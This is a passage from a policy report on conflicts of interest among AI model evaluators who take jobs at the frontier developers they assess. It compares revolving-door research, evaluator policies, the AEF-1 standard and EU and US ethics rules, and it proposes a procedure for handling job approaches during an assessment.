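Research on auditors mostly concerns what happens after they join a client. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, found that companies with a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals in 1998 and 1999 than other companies, after allowing for other likely causes. Accruals are the parts of reported profit that don't correspond to cash received or paid in the period, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are manipulating earnings.

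The former partners already worked for the companies when the accruals appeared, so this result does not show that they had been lenient before they left, although people often cite it as evidence that auditors are lenient toward future employers. Their old colleagues may have trusted them too much, or the former partners may have known what the auditors would accept. Companies that wanted aggressive accounts may also have been more inclined to hire them. The study does not show which of these happened.

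Other studies of auditors have produced conflicting results. In a letter to the SEC, Geiger (2002) reported higher discretionary accruals (those that managers can influence) at companies that hired finance staff from their current audit firm than at companies that hired from elsewhere. Geiger took this as support for restricting such moves, but said the data could not show whether a restriction would work. DeHaan and colleagues list other studies, including later ones by Geiger and co-authors, as finding no change or an improvement in the quality of accounts after a company hired a former auditor. The auditing evidence is therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of any effect.

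A few other findings suggest that former officials help their new employers. The SEC collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers, although criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives were no less common. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 companies. A company was more likely to win government contracts after it appointed someone who had left a federal agency within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio think the person's knowledge explains this. Still, the simpler contracts that followed such appointments were more likely to need renegotiation, at extra cost to the government.

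### Why the results differ

The groups faced different temptations, and some of their mistakes were easier to discover than others:

| Group | Did they judge a future employer's work? | Can others check the judgment later? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Yes | Only roughly, through citations | More lenient to future employers |
| Analysts rating companies | Yes | Partly, against markets and rival ratings | Slightly inflated ratings for future employers |
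| Moody's analysts rating securitised debt | Some did | Yes, through corrections and losses | More accurate overall, with some favouritism |
| SEC trial lawyers | No | Partly, through court records | Tougher if they joined specialist firms |
| Bank regulators | Not recorded | Seldom | More departures when enforcement was strict |

The studies disagree mostly because only some of the people studied had judged their future employer itself. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers can be usefully compared because both usually moved to law firms that represented others. The patent examiners had decided applications from the firms they later joined and were lenient, while the SEC lawyers had never opposed their future firms and some were unusually tough. Kempf's study allows an even more useful comparison because it finds both patterns at one agency, where analysts gained from being accurate in general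 and from being generous to a particular bank.

AI evaluators will usually be in the same position as the patent examiners, because there are so few frontier developers that an evaluator who joins one has quite likely already assessed it. Evidence that regulators who leave for industry are strict on average gives little reassurance about such evaluators.

It also matters whether errors come to light. At Moody's, a separate team corrected the ratings and investors eventually learned how much the bonds had lost, so banks could tell which analysts had been right, and careful work made an analyst more attractive to them. A bad patent can go unnoticed for years, and citations indicate patent quality only on average. Still, scrutiny does not seem to remove favouritism altogether. Company credit ratings are public, and analysts at other agencies rate the same companies, yet Cornaggia and her co-authors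 found some inflation.

In AI evaluation, mistakes are easier to expose in some tasks than in others. If a tester misses a flaw in a developer's monitoring, the next tester or an attacker may find it, and the developer will know who missed it. A conclusion that catastrophic risk is low is much harder to prove wrong, because a catastrophe may not happen even if the risk was high. This is another reason to expect favouritism in overall risk judgments rather than in searches for technical flaws.

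Examiners may also be more rigorous when their skills are useful to many employers, because good work can impress all of them. This fits the finding that the SEC lawyers were tougher when they went on to firms that specialised in SEC cases. But the patent examiners were lenient even though their skills were useful to any patent firm. So broadly useful skills can encourage rigour, but they do not seem to prevent favouritism when an examiner is judging a likely employer's work.

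Most AI evaluators have skills they could use at any developer, such as getting a model to reveal its full abilities or breaking its safeguards. Evaluators embedded in one company also learn things that are useful only there, such as how its internal systems fit together and which of its engineers to ask. The more of their value to employers comes from this knowledge, the more they depend on that company's good opinion. Embedding may therefore weaken one of the incentives that made Kempf's analysts more accurate.

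AI evaluators who hope for industry jobs are more likely to favour one developer slightly, in judgments that nobody can easily check, than to be lenient across the board. Their technical work may well be better than average. These conclusions are inferred from other professions, and the size of the effect among AI evaluators could be quite different.

### Measuring the effect among AI evaluators

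None of these studies covers AI evaluators, and no other published study seems to measure the effect among them. Such a study would be difficult because there isn't even a public count of how many evaluators join the companies they assessed. Tabakovic and Wollmann could link each decision to the person who made it and then to that person's next employer. A similar study of AI evaluators would need the names of the people who worked on each assessment, what each of them decided, and where they worked afterwards. It would also need the dates of any job talks, which patent records don't contain, so that a researcher could compare someone's decisions before and after the talks began.

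The small number of assessments is a bigger obstacle. If the effect were as large as the 8.5-point gap among patent examiners, on the same base of 63%, a simple comparison would need roughly 470 decisions about future employers and as many about other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. METR lists only fifteen model evaluations in three and a half years.

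A study could instead look at smaller decisions, such as whether to ask for more data, extend a test or contest a redaction. An evaluator may make dozens of these in one assessment, and evaluation organisations could record each decision and who made it. But decisions by the same person in the same assessment tend to be similar, so a study would need more than 470 of them in each group.

Researchers would also have to know what an unbiased evaluator would have decided. The credit-rating study could use other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. OpenAI's outside assessors each use their own methods, so one could be more lenient than another without being biased. A fairer test would be to give the same logs to a second evaluator who had no prospect of a job at the developer and did not know the first evaluator's conclusions. The developer would have to let the second evaluator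 see the confidential material too.

Patent examiners get their applications almost at random, but an AI evaluator who admires a developer may volunteer to assess it. Any leniency might then come from that admiration rather than the prospect of a job. An evaluation organisation could assign its qualified staff at random, but even METR would often have few people to choose from. Several organisations would probably have to pool their records for years before anyone could detect an effect of the size found in other fields.

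## Finding which rules bind an AI evaluator today

Restrictions on AI evaluators joining a developer they have just assessed depend mostly on whether the evaluators work for a government. Civil-service rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union limit what officials may do after they leave, sometimes for life. The published rules for private evaluators mainly cover ties during an assessment, such as owning shares in the developer or holding a second job there.

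The first place to look for the rules that bind a particular person is their employer's policy, followed by the contract that gives them access to the developer, the standard their report follows, and the law that applies to the assessment. Several of these can apply at once. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic comes under both METR's policy and Anthropic's access terms, and METR has also used AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations.

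Each document may address past ties, present ties, job discussions or later employment, and a rule on one of these seldom covers the others. An evaluator who owns no shares in a developer and has never worked there can still have a job offer from it. Policies also change, so the date of an assessment matters. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, promises a time-stamped record of changes to its principles, so a reader can work out which version applied to an old assessment.

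### The evaluator's employer

METR's summary of its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. The summary doesn't distinguish between kinds of ties, so it is broad enough to cover a past job or current job talks. But it lets METR decide what mitigation is possible, and disclosing a conflict doesn't take anyone off the work. METR staff should read the full policy before relying on the summary.

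METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies is more specific. It also covers donations made at their direction, such as a gift an employee asks a foundation to make. The ban applies to METR's income and doesn't restrict its researchers' careers, so these companies can still discuss jobs with METR researchers, as Anthropic has done with one.

Apollo Research takes payment from the companies it evaluates and generally asks for a fair market rate. It published four conflict-of-interest rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and work that would misrepresent its research. It also recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation.

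Shares in the developer are clearly a financial interest. A job offer worth several hundred thousand dollars a year would also be one in the ordinary sense, but the published rule doesn't define the term, so someone at Apollo has to decide. None of the four rules mentions job talks or later employment. Apollo calls the rules "some details" of an internal policy, so the full version may settle the point. Apollo's rule on grants already covers companies it only expects to evaluate, and a similar rule for staff could cover companies they expect to join.

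SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it says which in every public report. It doesn't let developers control its research, and it discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment. Like METR, it has a longer conflict-of-interest policy, which an evaluator with a job offer would also need to check.

Employers in California generally can't forbid evaluators from joining the companies they assessed, because Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most contract terms that stop people from working in their profession. METR is based in Berkeley, so if its employment contracts barred researchers from joining Anthropic for a year, a court would probably refuse to enforce the ban. Recusal and disclosure rules avoid this problem because they govern what researchers do while METR still employs them.

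### The contract with the developer

Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator negotiating a job with that company would normally pass this test, because they probably won't receive shares until they start work and their current employer still pays their salary. The test is harder to apply to someone who has accepted an offer from Anthropic and resigned, since they will depend on Anthropic for their whole income in a month or two. A stricter reading of "financially dependent" would exclude them, but Anthropic's test is worded in the present tense.

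OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of its outside assessors. An Apollo evaluator who wants to know whether Apollo's agreement restricts job offers has to read the signed contract, and an evaluator at Transluce or Goodfire would have to read their own organization's contract.

Four kinds of clause are worth looking for in any such contract:

- a duty of confidentiality that continues after the assessment, which may limit the work someone can do for a rival developer
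- a ban on working at two developers at once, an idea that developers were discussing in October
- a promise by the developer not to recruit members of the team while they are assessing it
- a duty to report job talks, with the name of the person who must receive the report.

Confidentiality is the most likely of these to affect someone after a move, and its effect depends on what they knew. METR assigns information to six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover information about unreleased models and about METR's relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding. Records of who had access at each level would help show which secrets a departing researcher knows.

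Another weakness of using a contract as a revolving-door rule is that the parties, usually the developer and the evaluation organisation, can each waive a clause written for their own benefit. If Anthropic wanted to hire a METR researcher and METR didn't object, nobody else, including the people who rely on METR's findings, could normally use the contract to stop the move.

Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An individual evaluator who did not sign the accord has no obligations under it.

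### The standard behind the report

The AI Evaluator Forum wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. It includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in for each report. SecureBio says it follows the standard in every model assessment. METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce has adopted it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health. Readers can check METR's and Transluce's other reports individually to see whether they follow the standard.

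As Bak-Coleman quotes it, section 2.4(5) requires evaluators to answer whether any members of their team "simultaneously work for the system provider [the developer] or its direct competitors". Because this covers only simultaneous work, someone who left the developer last week can truthfully answer no, and so can someone who will start there next week. This gap is one of Bak-Coleman's main complaints about the standard.

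He gives two examples of past ties that the question did not cover. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025 and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental-health report, which evaluated the same model. Neither man was working for OpenAI at the time of the evaluation, so "no" was the right answer to the question.

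Scientific journals usually go back further. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Until 2029, that rule would require Cunningham to declare his time at OpenAI.

AEF-1 also sets a broader duty in Section 2.4, which requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". That could easily include a recent job or a pending offer. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment and separately disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. An evaluator who only fills in the checklist may answer that question accurately and still breach the broader duty.

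Some ties belong to the organisation rather than its staff. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It does not mention control by a competitor, although section 2.4(3) requires disclosure of a competitor's equity stake. Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors in November, and Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it in any report that follows AEF-1, but could continue the assessment.

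In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, after several developers had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 people, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, signed it in a personal capacity. The letter says that embedded evaluation organisations should disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. At a minimum, it says, frontier companies should not own or govern these organisations or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings. The condition about other business would be hardest for large consultancies to meet, since they sell many services besides evaluation.

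None of the letter's five conditions mentions later employment. One asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, such as lawsuits or loss of funding, for unflattering conclusions. Refusing to hire a critic could also be retaliation, but it would be much harder to prove because companies reject most applicants and rarely have to explain why.

The letter binds neither its signatories nor the developers. Its signatories want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and cite AEF-1 as an early example. For now, the letter is mainly useful as a record of what many people in the field consider the minimum, and it includes no restrictions on later jobs.

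### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The European Union has binding rules for one group of private evaluators, the independent experts whom the Commission appoints under the AI Act. Most of the details are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Because the rules depend on who appoints the evaluator, Article 3 does not apply if Anthropic invites METR to evaluate a model under a private agreement, even if Anthropic sells that model in Europe.

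Article 3 tells the Commission what to consider when it judges an expert's independence:

- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider (the AI Act's term for a developer)
- whether the expert has already conducted evaluations for the Commission
- whether the expert has had a contract with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

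The 12-month test was in the March 2026 draft and remains in the final text. It is backward-looking and fairly flexible. The words "at least" allow the Commission to look further back, and a contract within the period is something to "take into account" rather than an automatic bar.

That flexibility is probably unavoidable, because a strict ban on recent contracts would exclude most of the organisations that have tested frontier models. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate one of Anthropic's models this month, for example, it would have to weigh the work METR's staff began inside Anthropic in October. It would also have to weigh METR's November agreement with OpenAI, because contracts with any provider count.

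How the test applies to a person's old job is less clear when the appointed expert is an organisation. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR this year. If the Commission appointed Benton personally, his employment contract with Anthropic would fall within the 12 months for at least part of 2026. If it appointed METR, the contract would not be METR's, and the Commission would have to rely on the reference to shared personnel or on its general view of METR's independence.

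Each expert must also make a declaration of interest. The regulation refers to Article 10(3) of Implementing Regulation 2025/454 for the declaration's form. Regulation 2025/454 set up the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The AI Act requires panel members' declarations to be public. The Commission may appoint panel members to an evaluation without a separate call for applicants, so some of the experts may already have a public declaration.

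Once appointed, an expert "shall remain independent throughout the period of appointment". The Commission may end the appointment if a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on that independence. Accepting a job at the developer would surely qualify as such a change, since it creates a contract between the expert and the developer. Early job talks create no contract, so the Commission would have to treat them as a breach of the general duty of independence. That would be reasonable, but Article 3 doesn't mention job talks, and an expert might honestly believe that an informal chat with a recruiter was harmless.

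Developers can also challenge an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may then dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. The dismissal clause refers to observations under Article 3(4), apparently by mistake, because the right to submit them is in Article 3(5).

Articles 3 and 4, which cover the experts' independence and selection, set no limit on where they may work after the appointment ends. An expert could finish evaluating a model and join its developer the following week. The duty of secrecy would continue, because the regulation applies Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to the experts, and that article forbids them from disclosing professional secrets even after their duties end. This would protect the developer's rivals if the expert had also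 tested their models, but it does not address the risk of an expert softening findings about a future employer.

The regulation does cover later jobs for another group, the outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom a developer may engage to read the unredacted case file when the Commission is considering a fine. They cannot be the developer's employees at the time. If they take a job with the developer, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it, Article 8 requires them and the developer to tell the Commission promptly and describe the terms. They must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the confidential documents.

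This is a duty to give notice, and it does not let the Commission block the job. It is still more than Articles 3 and 4 require of the experts who tested the model. An AI evaluator could come under either set of rules, depending on whether the Commission or the developer hired them for the case.

Article 2 allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the systems that run it, at any level that the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called similar wording in the draft a meaningful step towards rigorous evaluations. With such access, the Commission's experts would be in much the same position as METR's team at Anthropic.

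Developers choose the external evaluators who work under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with systemic risk, meaning those capable of large-scale harm. The code is voluntary, and the 12-month test for the Commission's own experts does not extend to it, so an evaluator hired under the code should check the chapter's terms and the contract. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers these evaluators' qualifications and independence. It can influence later rules but is not binding.

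### Government testers

Staff of the American institute, CAISI, are federal employees, so the general conflict-of-interest laws apply to them. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for them to work on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The law in effect treats the prospective employer's financial interests as the employee's own, which settles the question that Apollo's published rule leaves open. Federal ethics regulations require recusal from the time an employee starts seeking the job, which can be well before any negotiation. They also generally restrict work on matters involving a former employer for a year after the employee leaves it.

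Section 207 permanently bans former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their official responsibility in their last year. Senior staff also may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year after leaving.

None of these rules stops a CAISI tester from taking a job at a developer. A former tester of Claude could join Anthropic at once and privately advise its staff on how to respond to CAISI, as long as someone else communicated with the agency. The laws allow moves like Elizabeth Kelly's to Anthropic in 2025. They mainly limit former employees' influence on their old colleagues. The recusal rule addresses the risk that evaluators will soften findings about a prospective employer, but it works only if they disclose the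 job talks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department, so the Business Appointment Rules for civil servants apply to its staff. These rules can require approval for an outside job, for example when an official has dealt with the new employer or has seen its competitors' commercial secrets. Many AISI testers would have done both. Approval may come with conditions or a waiting period, and the restrictions can last up to two years after the official leaves.

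Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on job moves by the most senior people. The government then abolished it and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. Departments handle applications from more junior staff, so an ordinary AISI tester would apply to their own department. The rules are not statutory, and the government has few ways to enforce them against someone who has already left.

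Officials at the EU AI Office come under the EU's Staff Regulations. While in post, they must report any personal interest that could impair their independence in a matter they are handling. For two years after leaving, they must tell their institution before they take a new job. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. Articles 3 and 4 give the Commission no such power over the outside experts it appoints.

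American law may soon cover private evaluators too. Congress is considering bills on independent verification, including the FRONTIER Act, and Illinois's annual audits of large developers begin in 2028. An organisation that plans to do such work should check the final texts for employment clauses before signing staff contracts that will still be in force when the audits start.

The table sets out the main rules. "Check policy" and "check contract" mark points that depend on a fuller document than the published summary.

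| Body | Past ties | Job talks | Later employment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mitigate or disclose | Mitigate or disclose; one case disclosed | Check policy | Check policy |
| Apollo | Recusal if a financial interest remains | Recusal if they count as a financial interest | None in the published rules | Removal from the evaluation |
| SecureBio | Disclose if relevant | Disclose if relevant | Check policy | Check policy |
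| AEF-1 | General duty to disclose | General duty to disclose | Outside the employment question | Depends on the evaluator that adopts it |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Disclose and mitigate | Disclose and mitigate | Not mentioned | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI access terms | Check contract | Check contract | Check contract | Check contract |
| Experts appointed by the European Commission | Contracts over at least 12 months count | Must remain independent | No bar in Articles 3 and 4; secrecy continues | End of the appointment |
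| CAISI staff | Usually one year's recusal from a former employer's matters | Recusal | Job allowed; limits on contacting government | Criminal or civil penalties |
| UK AISI staff | Declare conflicts | Declare conflicts | Approval, conditions or a wait, for up to two years | Discipline while in post; little afterwards |
| EU AI Office officials | Declare personal interests | Declare personal interests | Notice for two years; institution may forbid the job | Disciplinary action |

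## Handling job talks while an assessment is under way

Few published rules specify what a private evaluator should do when a developer offers a job to someone working on an assessment. METR faced this situation during its study of AI research acceleration at Anthropic, and its November report seems to be the only public account of an evaluator handling it.

### The METR disclosure

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had discussed a job with one of the evaluators and made an offer, which the evaluator turned down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. METR was arguably more open than its policy summary requires. In that summary, METR promises to disclose conflicts it has not mitigated, and it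 could have argued that the review was enough mitigation.

Bot Mutiny doesn't name the person or say when the talks took place. The timing matters because someone who turned Anthropic down in August would have had the offer in mind for very little of the assessment, while someone who did so in late October would have had it in mind as the team settled its conclusions. The account also doesn't say who approached whom, what the person worked on, whether they kept working during the talks, or whether the review changed anything.

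One person's opinion could have mattered a good deal because the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and its main results were judgments. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most, but not all, of the team supported the main estimate.

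Bias is harder for a reviewer to catch in an interview than in a data analysis, because a colleague can rerun the analysis from the same files, while interview notes show only the questions someone thought to ask. The team held about fifteen interviews. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Nothing published links the job talks to that decision, but a reviewer could easily miss how hard an evaluator argues for a cancelled check.

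The job talks may also be relevant to a second publication, METR's review of Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, which was part of the same assessment and came out the same day. If the person worked on both publications, readers of both needed to know about the talks.

Like METR's policy, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, allows review as an alternative to recusal. Staff who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may then recuse them or give their work extra scrutiny. Recusal is compulsory only for people who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. The policy doesn't mention job talks, so Transluce would have to decide whether an offer amounts to a significant financial interest.

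### Bak-Coleman's objection

METR's report also included the AEF-1 checklist, with the answer "No" to its question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman objected on December 3 that an evaluator "could be sitting on a job offer" and still count as independent under this question. He listed the METR case as an example of this loophole. His entry doesn't mention that the evaluator declined the offer or that a colleague reviewed the work, which makes METR's handling look worse than it was.

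Because that answer was accurate and METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, the criticism applies more to AEF-1 than to METR. Anyone comparing checklists would see the same "No" for this assessment as for one in which nobody had discussed a job. If another report doesn't mention job talks, readers can't tell whether there were none or the evaluator left them out.

A second question would fix this: "Between the start of planning and publication, did anyone who worked on or supervised this evaluation have any contact with the developer or a direct competitor about a job?" A "yes" answer should include the dates, the outcome and what the evaluator did about it.

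After Bak-Coleman's first post in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he wrote the second post in response. Neither METR nor the AI Evaluator Forum seems to have replied publicly to the second post, but it is only two days old. METR could fairly say that it met AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts.

### When the duty starts and ends for US officials

Section 208, the criminal law that bars CAISI staff from handling a prospective employer's affairs, applies once an official is negotiating for a job or has any arrangement to take one. Negotiating includes any two-way discussion aimed at agreeing on a job, even if nobody has mentioned a salary or a particular post.

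The earlier duty to step aside, in subpart F of 5 CFR part 2635, depends on whether an employee is "seeking employment". This includes negotiating, contacting an employer about a possible job (for example, by sending a CV), and answering an employer's approach with anything other than a rejection. Asking only for an application form or ignoring a recruiter's message does not count.

In one example from the regulations, which would probably surprise many AI evaluators, a state official praises a federal health employee's work and asks her to call if she ever wants to leave the government. If she says that she is happy where she is but will remember his interest, she has rejected the approach and can carry on working. If she says that she can't discuss a job until she finishes a project affecting the state's funding, but would like to talk then, she has begun seeking employment. The second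 answer leaves her working on the project with a job in prospect, even though it sounds more scrupulous.

The duty usually ends when either side rejects the possibility of a job and all discussions have stopped. If an employee sent an unsolicited CV and heard nothing encouraging, it ends after two months. An agency can keep an employee off the work for longer if a reasonable person's doubts about the agency's integrity would outweigh its need for that employee.

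The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires senior officials who file public financial disclosure reports to notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations or reaching an agreement. The notice must name the employer and give the date the negotiations or agreement began. Many testers at CAISI probably aren't senior enough for this rule to apply, but they must still recuse themselves.

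Officials working on larger government purchases have a stricter duty, which suits AI evaluation better. Under section 2103 of Title 41, an official who has any contact with a bidder about a job must promptly report it in writing, even if the bidder raised the subject and the official is not interested. The official must then either reject the possibility of a job or withdraw from the purchase. The law also penalises a bidder that holds job talks with an official it knows has not complied.

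### When the duty starts and ends for auditors

Under the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), members of an audit team and others who can influence the audit must promptly tell their firm if they intend to seek a job with the client, discuss one, or receive a specific offer. They must also leave the engagement until they have rejected the offer or are no longer seeking the job. Otherwise the firm's independence is impaired. A colleague who learns of such talks should tell the firm too.

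The firm then has to consider whether the person's earlier work needs more checking. For audits of listed companies, Independence Standards Board Standard No. 3 (2000) requires the firm to review that work to determine whether the person was sceptical enough of the client. An auditor leaves the team and has their work reviewed, whereas the published accounts of METR's case mention only a review.

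The general rules for federal employees and the AICPA code treat some common situations differently:

| Event | Federal employee | Auditor under the AICPA code |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter sends a general message; no reply | No recusal | No duty unless the auditor intends to pursue it |
| Employer sends a specific offer; no reply | No recusal | Report it and leave the engagement |
| Reply asks to talk later | Recusal starts | Report it and leave the engagement |
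| Employee sends an unsolicited CV | Recusal starts | Report it and leave, if not already done |
| One side rejects the idea and talks stop | Recusal ends unless the agency extends it | May return |
| No response to an unsolicited CV | Recusal ends after two months | May return once no longer seeking the job |

### A procedure for an evaluation team

An evaluation organisation could combine the reporting duty for purchasing officials with the auditors' rules on removal and review. It would need a conflicts officer, meaning someone outside the assessment team who receives reports and decides what happens next. The procedure would have five steps:

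1. The evaluator reports any contact about a job with the assessed developer or a direct competitor within one business day, whoever started it. The report gives the date, the people involved and any reply.
2. By the end of the next business day, the evaluator either rejects the assessed developer's approach in writing or leaves the assessment. Asking to talk later counts as interest. The team lead then removes the evaluator's access to drafts, meetings and the developer's systems.
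3. A colleague with no job prospects at the developer reviews the work the evaluator has already done on the assessment.
4. The organisation discloses the contact in every publication that draws on the assessment.
5. The conflicts officer decides in writing whether and when the evaluator may return.

Evaluators have to report even the approaches they reject, because otherwise they alone would decide whether a reply was firm enough. These reports also show the organisation whether a developer is approaching several members of a team. Embedded evaluators will hear many friendly remarks, and reporting every compliment would be too burdensome, so they need to report a remark like "you should apply for our team" but not one like "your work is excellent".

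Contact with a competitor of the assessed company needs more judgment. An evaluator can favour a prospective employer by being harsh on its rival, as the stock analysts did when they turned pessimistic about their future employers' rivals. But there are so few frontier developers that automatic recusal could leave nobody to do the work. The conflicts officer could require recusal if the assessment compares the two companies and otherwise order a closer review.

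The review should go back to the start of the assessment, because the evaluator may have wanted the job long before anyone mentioned it. The reviewer should first check overall risk judgments, softened wording and redactions the evaluator accepted, then look for tests that stopped early and data requests nobody followed up. A log of such decisions will help, if the team kept one.

### An approach in week 6

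Suppose a team of five works full-time on an 11-week assessment from January 11 to March 26, 2027. On Tuesday, February 16, in week 6, an engineering manager at the developer writes to one of the evaluators to ask whether she would consider joining his group. She forwards the message to the conflicts officer that afternoon and has until the end of Wednesday to decide.

If the evaluator replies that she isn't interested, she stays on the team. The officer records the exchange, asks the developer not to approach her again, and has a colleague check her main judgments. The published report says that one evaluator rejected an approach about a job.

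Suppose instead that she replies on Wednesday, February 17, that she would be glad to talk once the assessment is over. She leaves the team that day, and the lead closes her access. She writes a handover note listing the tests she has run, the tests still to do and the data she has asked for, but no conclusions. Between February 18 and March 2, a colleague reviews her 27 working days on the project. He finds that she stopped one attack on the developer's safeguards after two attempts, although the plan allowed five. He makes the other three and doesn't need to settle whether she had a good reason to stop.

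The developer makes her an offer anyway, and she declines it in writing on Friday, March 5. The auditors' code would let her return the following Monday, and so would the federal rules unless the agency extended her recusal. But only three weeks of the assessment remain, and the team will spend them writing its conclusions and negotiating redactions, when favouritism seems most likely. The developer could also renew the offer after publication. It would be safer to keep her off this assessment and let her work on later ones, provided the talks really have ended. The case for letting her return would be stronger if the talks had begun and ended during the first week.

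The report could then say: "One of five evaluators expressed interest in a job at the developer on February 17 and left the assessment that day. She declined an offer on March 5. A colleague reviewed her earlier work and extended one test."

The team loses 28 working days to her absence and nine to the review, together about 13% of the 275 days planned. A team the size of METR's at Anthropic would lose 27% if one full-time member were absent on the same dates. An organisation that accepts embedded work should probably include some spare time in its plan.

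### Naming the evaluator

Publishing the person's name would let readers see which parts of the work they did and whether they later joined the developer. Medical journals publish competing interests under each author's name. But job talks are more sensitive than past consulting work, and naming someone who rejected an offer could embarrass them for behaving well. If evaluators expect publicity, some will not report an approach, and the procedure depends on those reports.

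Leaving out the name gives limited privacy in a small team, because readers can guess who it is and may suspect the wrong person. Still, the organisation can publish the person's role, the dates, the outcome and the result of the review, and keep the name in an internal register. If the person accepts the job, the organisation should add the name to the report, since the move will usually become public anyway. In METR's case, readers would learn more from dates and a description of the person's work than from the name.

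### Keeping scarce expertise

Sometimes the evaluator with the job offer is the only person who understands a test. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise used by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which let people with a relevant tie to a company discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator in job talks could similarly explain how a test works without deciding what its results mean.

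This safeguard is weaker when one expert knows far more than everyone else, because colleagues may adopt the expert's view. Written questions and answers help, since the reviewer can later check what the expert told the team. The expert should have no part in the wording of the conclusions or in talks about redactions.

Another evaluation organisation could also lend a replacement. In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, which would make it easier to find someone who already has access. Unless the developer approves the arrangement in advance, confidentiality terms could delay it for weeks. If no replacement is available, the team can extend the deadline or leave the affected part of the assessment without a conclusion. A developer waiting to release a model might dislike both options, so it makes sense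 to agree on them before work starts.

Federal law allows written waivers when an official's interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. An evaluation organisation could do the same, but an offer worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year would rarely pass that test. If the organisation lets the person continue anyway, it should say so in the report and explain why.

### Restricting approaches by the developer

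A developer could promise not to approach anyone on the team until the assessment is published. This would prevent the situation in the example without requiring the evaluator to give up any work. The developer is also better placed to comply, because it knows who is assessing it and can tell its recruiters and managers not to approach them.

The promise would not stop an evaluator from applying for an advertised job or hoping for an offer later. A complete ban on hiring would be broader but riskier. American competition authorities treat some agreements between employers not to recruit each other's staff as crimes, but are more tolerant of narrow restrictions that a genuine collaboration needs. California's law against restraints on employment could also create legal problems. A promise that covers only approaches to named team members during one assessment would be easier to defend, but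 the parties should still get legal advice.

Government procurement law suggests a useful addition. If an evaluator makes the first contact, the developer could agree not to discuss a job until the conflicts officer confirms that the evaluator has reported the contact and left the assessment. The evaluator could still pursue the job, and the organisation would no longer rely entirely on the evaluator to report the talks.

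## Comparing cooling-off periods for supervisors, auditors and rating analysts

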